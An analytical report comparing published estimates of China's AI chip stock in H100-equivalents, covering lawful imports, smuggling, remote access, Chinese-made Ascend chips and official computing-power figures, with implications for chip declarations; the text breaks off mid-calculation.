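# Why Estimates of National AI Chip Stocks Disagree, and What They Could Check

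## The chips, the unit of measure and the published totals

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized processors called AI chips or accelerators. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and work together in data centers, often by the thousand. The number of chips a company has limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve, so governments treat them as a strategic good. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022. Chinese makers, above all Huawei, have tried to supply substitutes, and smugglers have brought some of the restricted chips into China.

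Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips the country has. The Chinese government publishes a figure for total computing capacity but no count of chips, smugglers publish no figures, and Chinese companies also rent many chips located in other countries. Analysts have therefore estimated the number from outside. Their totals matter for judging whether export controls work. They would also matter if states agreed to report or limit their AI chips. Each state would then make a declaration of the chips it holds, and other states would want something to compare it with. An estimate made without the declaring state's cooperation can serve as that external baseline. Both the declaration and the estimate describe a stock, which is all the chips a country holds on a given date, not the number it acquires in a year.

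### Which chips China could buy, and when

Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, released its A100 in 2020 and sold it freely in China for two years. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance and the bandwidth of their links to other chips. The restrictions covered the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as those chips but slower links. Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted these too in October 2023, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by the analyst Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

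The 2023 rule was much stricter on arithmetic performance, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and unusually fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a license. The US government lifted that restriction in July 2025. China then restricted H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling report by Epoch AI, a San Francisco research group whose chip data appear throughout work on this subject.

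The US government next allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, in December 2025. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100 but has more and better memory, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Since January 2026 the government has considered license applications for the H200 and comparable chips under certain conditions. Exporters must show that American buyers do not lose out, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the sales to help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s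 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

Nvidia has never had permission to sell China the B200, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation, so any B200 in the country was smuggled. Huawei needs no American license to sell its Ascend 910B and 910C to Chinese customers, but American controls limit those chips indirectly by restricting the manufacturing equipment and memory needed to make them.

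| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip | Lawful sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | No |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.00 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | Late 2023 to April 2025; US restriction lifted July 2025, then Chinese import restrictions |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | Since December 2025, under license |
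| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 | No |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 | Domestic product |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | Domestic product |

### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ widely in speed. A B200 does about seventeen times as much arithmetic per second as an H20, as the third column of the table shows. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. ChinaTalk's count of 650,000 Ascend 910Cs converts to about 499,000 H100e, and its count of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs to about 202,000.

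The 8 bits in the definition are the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses 8-bit rates because AI companies now widely run models at that precision and the major laboratories also train at it. The choice seldom affects the ratio between two chips, because halving the number length roughly doubles the speed of both. The rates in the definition are also "dense" ones. Nvidia advertises a doubled rate as well, but it applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that assigns the world's chips to their owners, leaves that doubling out.

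H100e measures only arithmetic performance, so it can understate how useful a chip like the H20 is. ChinaTalk's 1,495,352 H20s come to only 223,658 H100e. But when a model writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, and memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This is consistent with the finding in IFP's *The H20 Problem* that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running trained models.

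If chips were counted by inference performance and the 20% advantage held for every task, the same H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e value. ChinaTalk's figures give about the same number for all AI chips in China, measured in H100e. The advantage won't hold for all inference tasks, and the H20 remains a weak chip for training, but an H100e total still gives a badly wrong estimate of how many users China can serve. Epoch AI has since published an inference index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

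The figures for peak operations per second also come from manufacturers' specification sheets, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software match their rated performance. This affects a large part of the Chinese total, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which includes the same caveat about rated performance.

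Some analysts count in electric power instead. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, a figure repeated in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Converting that to H100e requires assuming which chips they are and whether the figure covers only the chips or whole data centers, which need about twice the power their chips draw. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, while a B200 draws about 1,000 watts and does two and a half times the work of an H100. The 1.5 gigawatts comes to about 1.1 million H100e if it covers whole data centers full of H100s, but about 3.8 million if it covers only the chips and all of them are B200s. National power estimates also disagree. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity, for AI and everything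 else, differ by a factor of 15.

### The totals side by side

Most estimators publish a median and a 90% interval, the range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number. They usually get both from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each uncertain input, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the total. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times in its simulation of smuggling. The middle result is the median, and the results at the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of the interval. The interval can be no better than the input ranges, and running more draws can't correct for a channel of supply that the analyst missed.

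The best-known estimate for China is ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up lawful imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad. An estimate in a companion article, worked backward from AI workloads, is nearly the same. Epoch AI has published components but no grand total. The newest figure comes from an October 2026 IFP study which, according to ServerNews, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e now and will have access to 8.8 million in 2027. The Chinese government's own figure is 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. It appears in *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a notice from CCPIT, the state trade-promotion council.

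| Estimate | Date of stock | Scope | Total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | About end of 2025 | Lawful imports, smuggled, Chinese-made, remote access | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, less remote access | About end of 2025 | Chips in China | 1.8 million H100e | 1.1–3.0 million (sum of component limits) |
| Epoch AI, lawful and domestic | End of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought through official channels | about 1.2 million H100e (implied) | None for the implied sum |
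| Epoch AI, smuggled | End of 2025 | Chips physically moved into China | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| IFP, via ServerNews | October 2026 | Lawful imports, smuggled, Chinese-made, remote access | 4.6 million H100e | None reported |
| IFP forecast, via ServerNews | 2027 | Same | 8.8 million H100e | None reported |
| National Data Administration, via CCPIT | End of 2025 | "Intelligent computing power" | 1.59 million petaflops | None |

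ChinaTalk's interval for the total, 1.75 million to 4.8 million, is the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits of its four components. Adding the limits would be correct if the components always erred in the same direction by the same degree, so that heavy smuggling, for example, always coincided with an undercount of Huawei. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. The correct width is presumably between these two, because some of the components share inputs. In its text, ChinaTalk is more cautious than either interval and claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

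### Remote access and other differences of scope

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is higher than the sum of Epoch AI's components, about 1.9 million, mostly because ChinaTalk includes remote access: chips in Malaysia, the United States or elsewhere that Chinese companies use over a network. Remote access is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total, at 1,026,000 H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its Chinese figures and counts them under the cloud company that owns them. Without remote access, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million.

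That near-match is partly luck. Epoch AI's 1.2 million for lawful and domestic chips is inferred from its remark that nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling allegations would equal roughly a quarter of that amount. ChinaTalk's figure for the same two channels is higher, about 1.36 million, because it includes some 204,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese makers that Epoch AI doesn't track, among them Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Without them ChinaTalk has 1.16 million, which is close to Epoch AI's number, as expected, since ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei counts from Epoch AI's data. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median is 660,000 and ChinaTalk's is 452,000, a gap of about 200,000 in the other direction that happens to cancel the first. Adding the smaller makers to Epoch AI's count would raise its figure for chips in China to about 2.1 million, some 13% above ChinaTalk's.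 The apparent gap of about a million H100e therefore shrinks to a disagreement of about 200,000 over smuggling.

Much of the gap between IFP's 4.6 million and the earlier estimates comes from their different dates. About 1 million of IFP's chips are accessed remotely, which leaves 3.6 million in China in October 2026, twice ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2025. China's official capacity figures rose by 54% in the first seven months of 2026. If the stock of chips grew at that pace from 1.8 to 2.1 million, it would have reached 3.4 to 3.8 million by the end of October. This check is crude, and the official capacity figures have problems of their own, but it suggests that IFP and the earlier estimators were counting much the same stock at different times.

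The percentages that newspapers often quote differ in scope in the same way. Epoch AI's database gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate adds about 3 percentage points. A later calculation from customs records, listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, estimates that China holds about 10% of the computing power sold worldwide since 2022. ChinaTalk's total, which includes remote access, is 14% of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses as the world's stock.

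The right scope depends on the question. An estimate of what Chinese companies can train or sell should clearly include chips they access remotely. Grunewald estimates that remotely accessed and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. It is harder to see how a declaration could include remotely accessed chips. Inspectors could visit a data center in Guizhou and count its chips, but chips that a Chinese company rents in the Malaysian state of Johor would appear, if anywhere, in Malaysia's declaration, and including them in China's too would count them twice. The natural baseline for a Chinese declaration is therefore the 1.8 to 2.1 million figure. That figure does not exactly match the chips located in China, because Epoch AI sorts chips by the buyer's nationality and only presumes that most of them are in China.

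A single company's chips can fall into different categories depending on where they are. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba and others from data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI values the 50,000 at about 111,000 H100e. If they are in Malaysian warehouses, they may count toward remote access or not count at all. If they went to China, they are part of the Chinese stock. A total like ChinaTalk's would be nearly the same in either case, but a baseline for a declaration would change by about 6%.

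For years, Chinese companies could generally rent remote access to restricted chips abroad without breaking American rules. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license for advanced chips when they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.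 Weeks before the rule, IFP forecast that remote access would grow to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, almost a third of its total for that year, but that growth now looks doubtful.

### Broken, retired and uninstalled chips

All these estimates count chips sold, made or smuggled, but none subtracts chips that have since failed or been scrapped. ChinaTalk mentions this omission. Epoch AI argues that it makes little difference, because AI chips last several years and sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is new.

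By ChinaTalk's count, the chips that China bought lawfully before the October 2023 rule (A100s, A800s, H800s and a few from AMD) come to about 218,000 H100e, or 12% of the country's total. Even if all of them had failed by the end of 2025, the total would fall only from 1.8 million to 1.6 million H100e. If 5% of chips of every type were lost each year, a more reasonable assumption, the total would fall by about 6%. Losses could be heavier among smuggled chips, because Nvidia won't service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

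The delay between delivery and use probably matters more than chip failures. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its designer books the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches a server assembler. Installation can then take weeks or months after the finished server arrives. If the stock grows by half in seven months, a three-month delay would leave the number of chips in operation about 17% below the number delivered. Unless an agreement specified how to count failed and uninstalled chips, a state that declared only working, installed chips could report a fifth or more below an outside estimate without hiding anything.

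### China's official figure

China publishes a figure that resembles a declaration. The National Data Administration, which is in charge of data policy, reported in its *Digital China Development Report 2025* that China's "intelligent computing power", the official term for capacity meant for AI, had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. The figure had already appeared in a speech on the agency's website in March 2026. A reader linked to it in the comments under ChinaTalk's article and asked whether it changed the estimate.

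It might, if one knew the length of the numbers behind it. The figure comes without a stated precision. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits and 1.98 petaflops at 8 bits, so the two conversions are:

- at 16 bits, 1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100s
- at 8 bits, 1,590,000 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 800,000 H100s

The choice of precision has little effect on a count in H100e, because it cancels out of the ratio, but here it changes the answer by a factor of two. If the official figure is for 16-bit precision, it is about 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips in China, a gap that failed and uninstalled chips could more than explain. If it is for 8-bit precision, China has reported less than half of what outsiders think it holds, and a third less than Epoch AI's count of lawful and domestic chips alone.

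The size of the official total thus suggests that it was measured at 16 bits, but its recent growth makes that less certain. The National Data Administration had announced 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), so the total doubled in about half a year. At 16 bits, the increase equals about 800,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total for all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever made, and it came when China was legally importing hardly any Nvidia chips. At 8 bits, the increase equals about 400,000 H100s, which is more believable. Operators may also have switched on chips they bought earlier, or the agency may have begun to count data centers it had missed.

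Later figures come from other agencies. The industry ministry gave 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) for the end of March 2026, as Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports, and 2,185 for the end of June. The state planning commission then gave more than 2,450 for the end of July, as ServerNews noted in *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). That makes about 300 exaflops in each of two quarters and then 265 in a single month, just where the source changes. The 54% growth that I—

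or anyone else—might compute from this series may therefore owe something to a change of bookkeeper.

Other Chinese figures don't settle the matter. A report by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, summarized by the journalist 谷, put China's AI computing capacity at 725 exaflops for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025. The official figure for the end of 2025 is 53% higher than that forecast. The state also directly monitors only part of the official total. The Xinhua reporter 高 (2025) writes in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that the state's new monitoring platform could observe 857 exaflops of computing resources in December 2025, about 54% of the capacity that the government reported for the end of that month. The rest must come from some other form of reporting, which may or may not cover smuggled chips, since their owners have reason to keep quiet about them.

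## Estimating legal imports from revenue and prices

Legal imports are the easiest part of China's stock to estimate because the sellers are American public companies that report their revenue every quarter. ChinaTalk is more confident in this component than in any other, and estimates it at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Its chip counts come from Epoch AI, which divides revenue by price because Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips of each type it sells.

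### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's quarterly accounts split its Data Center division's revenue into networking (such as cables and switches) and compute (chips and servers). In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the division's $115.3 billion. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud rental and treats the rest as hardware sales.

Epoch AI then assigns each chip a share of that revenue, which it infers from what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. It gives the A800 and H800 together roughly 20% of revenue through late 2023, a period when China accounted for 19% of data center sales. The H20 gets about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. Nvidia designed all three chips for China, so Epoch AI doesn't also have to estimate what fraction of them went there.

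The last step requires a price per chip, which has to come from press reports and analysts. Reuters reported that servers with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, or $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800. Most reports put the H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024. Epoch AI assumes $10,000 to $15,000 for that year and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025.

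The number of chips is then compute revenue times the chip's share of that revenue, divided by the chip's price. Overestimating the share by 10% makes the count 10% too high, while overestimating the price makes the count too low. The count's interval is calculated from the ranges for the inputs.

Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which bring in more revenue per chip than the chip's own price, so dividing revenue by that price overestimates the number of chips. By one parts estimate, a full eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone. Epoch AI thinks the average effect is much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, and it widened its price ranges to allow for the remaining effect. The method's worldwide estimates are within about 15% of the totals Nvidia has since disclosed.

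### The H20 count

For the H20, part of the calculation can start from a known sales figure. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025, which gives:

- at $13,000 each, about 354,000 chips
- at $10,000 each, 460,000 chips

Reuters reported that analysts estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million chips, worth over $12 billion. The two periods add up to 1.35 to 1.46 million chips, slightly below ChinaTalk's 1,495,352. Missing sales from January 2025 probably explain most of the difference. Nvidia's fiscal quarter began on January 27, so the sum leaves out nearly four weeks of sales, or about 80,000 chips at the 2024 pace. Adding them raises the range to 1.43 to 1.54 million, which includes ChinaTalk's figure.

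We can also use Epoch AI's own inputs instead of the analysts' figure. Thirteen percent of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion, or 1.09 million chips at a mid-range price of $12,200. The spring quarter adds about 400,000 at $11,400 each. The total is 1.49 million, almost exactly ChinaTalk's number. It could range from 1.24 million, if prices were at the top of the assumed ranges throughout, to 1.79 million, if they were at the bottom.

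This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's count comes from Epoch AI's data, so reproducing it only confirms the arithmetic. The analysts' estimate of one million chips may not be independent either, since it is exactly $12 billion divided by the widely reported price of $12,000.

A large order gives some outside support for the price. Just before the April 2025 restriction, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were waiting for about 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion, according to IFP. That is about $12,300 per chip, toward the upper end of Epoch AI's range for 2025. IFP also put the number of H20s already in China at roughly 1 million, half a million below ChinaTalk's estimate. IFP may have used a figure for the end of 2024, which would leave out the heavy sales of the following months.

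The order also shows why revenue is a better guide than orders. Adding the pending 1.3 million chips to IFP's 1 million would have put China's H20 stock at 2.3 million. But the US government stopped the shipments, and Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). H20 sales in the next quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, which works out to 4,000 to 5,000 chips.

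### Chips for China and chips for everyone

ChinaTalk gives one interval for all legal imports together. The last column of the table shows how much each count would change if the price were at either end of Epoch AI's range and everything else were correct.

| Chip | Count | H100e | Assumed price | Range from price alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | $10,000–15,000 | 161,000–242,000 |
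| A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | $10,000–15,000 | 99,000–148,000 |
| H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | $25,000–35,000 | 98,000–138,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | $10,000–15,000 (2024), $10,000–13,000 (2025) | 1.24–1.79 million |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 | No separate estimate | Could be far lower |

The A100's range is too narrow because the main uncertainty is China's share of sales, not the price. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so anyone estimating China's imports has to guess that share. If all $11.3 billion of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2023 had come from A100s at about $12,200 each, Nvidia would have sold about 930,000 of them. ChinaTalk's count corresponds to 21% of that total. A share of 15% would give 140,000 chips, and 30% would give 280,000.

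Nvidia began selling the A100 in June 2020, but Epoch AI starts its revenue model in 2022 because it reasons that older chips make up little of what is still in use. ChinaTalk presents its figure of 197,789 A100s as purchases over the two years before the October 2022 controls. If the figure comes only from Epoch AI's model, it misses the first year and a half of sales. The omission would not matter much, because ChinaTalk notes that demand for AI chips was at its lowest in 2020, and even doubling the number of A100s would add 62,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 1.8 million in China.

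ChinaTalk attributes most of the width of its interval to the A100s. I find that hard to square with the arithmetic.

The upper limit is about 107,000 H100e above the central figure. A100s alone could explain that difference only if China had bought 2.7 times as many as ChinaTalk estimates. Varying only the H20's price across its range changes the total by about 40,000 H100e in either direction, so uncertainty about price probably explains a good part of the gap between the upper and lower limits.

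The AMD figure is the weakest in the table relative to its size. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, designed the MI308X to comply with the 2023 rule. AMD's accounts combine revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI infers the split from a few remarks, such as a statement that AI chip sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024. According to Epoch AI's notes on the MI308X, it is unclear whether AMD shipped the chip in large quantities before the US government blocked exports in April 2025. If it did not, the estimate of lawful imports would fall by about 5%.

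### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

The largest disagreement about lawful imports comes from IDC. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, reports that IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million. Nvidia's H20 revenue for that year, including January, the spring quarter and small autumn sales, corresponds to only 440,000 to 550,000 chips. IDC's Nvidia figure is four to five times as high, a gap of about 1.7 million cards.

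Timing could explain some of the gap. Reuters says the data cover the AI server market, and if IDC counts a card when the finished server ships, some H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 would appear in 2025. But even if IDC's 2025 figure included every H20 that China ever bought, the total would be 1.5 million, still 700,000 short.

Smuggled chips don't easily explain the gap either. ChinaTalk estimates that 312,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, with an upper limit of 565,000. That upper limit equals 565,000 cards if they were all H100s or H200s, and fewer if many were the faster B200s. Adding 565,000 cards to all the H20s ever sold gives 2.06 million, which is still less than 2.2 million. Epoch AI's upper limit for smuggling is higher, at 1.6 million H100e, but it covers all years through 2025. It is also unclear how IDC would have learned of smuggled cards, or why it would list them as Nvidia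 shipments.

Epoch AI deliberately excludes the lower-grade cards that Nvidia sells for graphics and lighter AI work. It counts sales of the L40, a cheaper data center card, as zero and doesn't track gaming cards. In 2026 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of one such card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

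But those cards work out at nearly $12,000 each, and 1.7 million of them at that price would have cost about $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that Nvidia sold that much in L40s worldwide. For this explanation to hold, the cards in IDC's count would have to be much cheaper, or Nvidia would have to book them outside its data center revenue, as it does with gaming cards.

IDC's figure for AMD also seems too high to cover only AI chips. IDC estimates that AMD shipped roughly 160,000 cards in China in 2025, five times Epoch AI's count of MI308Xs for all years. At the $10,000 to $15,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the similar MI300X, those cards would have brought in $1.6 to $2.4 billion. AMD would then have made about as much from Chinese sales as it had said it would lose to export controls that year, which was $1.5 to $1.8 billion. IDC's count for Huawei, by contrast, is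 close to Epoch AI's. A broad definition of "accelerator card" could explain this pattern, since it would inflate the figures for companies that also sell graphics cards but not Huawei's.

This is still an inference, because the Reuters story names no card models, and the gap remains unexplained without a list of what IDC included. If the missing 1.7 million cards were real and each did as much arithmetic as an H20, they would add about 250,000 H100e to China's stock, or 14%. On the same assumption, the 3 million cards ordered in 2026 would add about 450,000, nearly as much as all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's total. An agreement on declarations would therefore have to define which cards count as AI chips, and that definition could matter more than any uncertainty about the price of an H20.

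### H200 deliveries in 2026

ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200 because the orders were still unresolved when it made its estimate. Those orders could have been large. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That fits later reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for up to 100,000 chips each.

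No H200 chips shipped to China at first. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

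In November, Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

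Dividing this revenue by Epoch AI's 2025 price range for the H100 and H200, $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, gives a rough count of 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The true number may be lower because the chips incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China. If Nvidia raised its prices by that much, the same revenue would cover only 64,000 to 87,000 chips.

Neither range fits the number of chips reportedly in storage. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing let them into the mainland. At Epoch AI's prices, they would be worth $13 to $18 billion, five to eight times what Nvidia said it had sold. For comparison, Nvidia reported worldwide data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have booked revenue on chips that the buyers haven't accepted, or the buyers may have ordered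 through companies in other countries. The 600,000 figure may also be wrong. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions about it.

Prices in China suggest that few of the chips have arrived. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 on the mainland.

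| What the figure counts | H200s | Increase in ChinaTalk's lawful total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the mainland by November 2026 (Grunewald) | about 40,000 | 9% |
| Chips implied by $2.4 billion of sales | 80,000–109,000 | 17–24% |
| Chips Beijing might approve in total | under 200,000 | up to 43% |
| Chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 130% |
| Chips the US rule could permit | up to 1 million | up to 217% |

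So far, the H200 has changed the lawful total by about a tenth and the whole stock by far less. But if Beijing released the chips stored in Hong Kong, lawful imports would more than double within weeks, to over a million H100e. Those chips would already belong in a Chinese declaration only if the agreement treated Hong Kong as part of the declared territory and counted chips in storage.

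## Estimating Chinese-made chips from production and shipment counts

About half of the AI computing power inside China comes from Chinese companies' chips. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips provide 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million, and Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of that amount. Huawei doesn't publish its chip sales, so Epoch AI can't estimate them from revenue as it does for Nvidia. Instead, it combines counts from other analysts, who either calculate production from what Huawei's suppliers can make or rely on people who know the company's plans.

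### From a wafer to a finished chip

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. A packaging plant joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. Huawei's Ascend 910B contains one processor die, and the 910C contains two.

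CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank report from early 2025, has a number for each step. The die measures 665.61 square millimeters, so about 80 fit on a standard wafer. Industry sources told CSIS that the yield was about 20% at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. For one wafer, that gives:

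- 80 dies × 20% = 16 good dies
- 16 ÷ 2 = 8 pairs
- 8 × 75% = 6 finished 910Cs

SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer process by the end of 2025. If all of them went to the 910C, at six chips per wafer, Huawei would get 3.6 million chips a year. CSIS thought this unlikely, because Huawei also needs the process for phones, laptops and network equipment, and SMIC has other customers. At the same rate, 200,000 910Cs a year would take 2,800 wafers a month, and 800,000 would take 11,000. Both are well within SMIC's capacity, so the estimate depends mostly on how many wafers SMIC sets aside for Ascend, which outsiders can only guess.

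The yield is also in dispute. The Financial Times put it at nearly 40% in February 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). CSIS's sources rejected that figure and stood by 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance.

Phone chip yields provide a rough check on the Ascend yield estimates. If defects fall at random, yield declines exponentially with die area. A 20% yield on the Ascend die would then mean about 72% on a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters, and a 40% yield would mean about 83%. CSIS heard that SMIC's yield on phone processors was 50–70%, which favors the lower Ascend figure. This is weak support because both numbers come from CSIS's anonymous sources.

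"Yield" doesn't always mean the same thing either. TrendForce relayed a report from late 2024 that gave yields of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C, although the two chips use the same die. The figures would be consistent if the 20% were the share of finished 910C packages that work, and the two dies in each package weren't tested beforehand. If half of the dies work, a quarter of the pairs would work, and packaging losses would reduce that to about a fifth. Whether Huawei packages dies without testing them is unknown.

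Production also takes a long time. JPMorgan's analysts allow six months from starting a wafer to completing the chip and two more for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. On that schedule, a wafer that SMIC started after April 2025 didn't become a usable chip until 2026, so SMIC's expansion late in 2025 can't have added to that year's count.

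### Memory as the limit

A finished chip needs every input, so the scarcest one limits output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, argues that memory became the scarcest input in 2025. The US government announced controls on exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China. Earlier deliveries and other suppliers brought China's total to about 13 million.

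A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in stacks of 16 gigabytes, so it needs eight stacks:

- 13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million 910Cs

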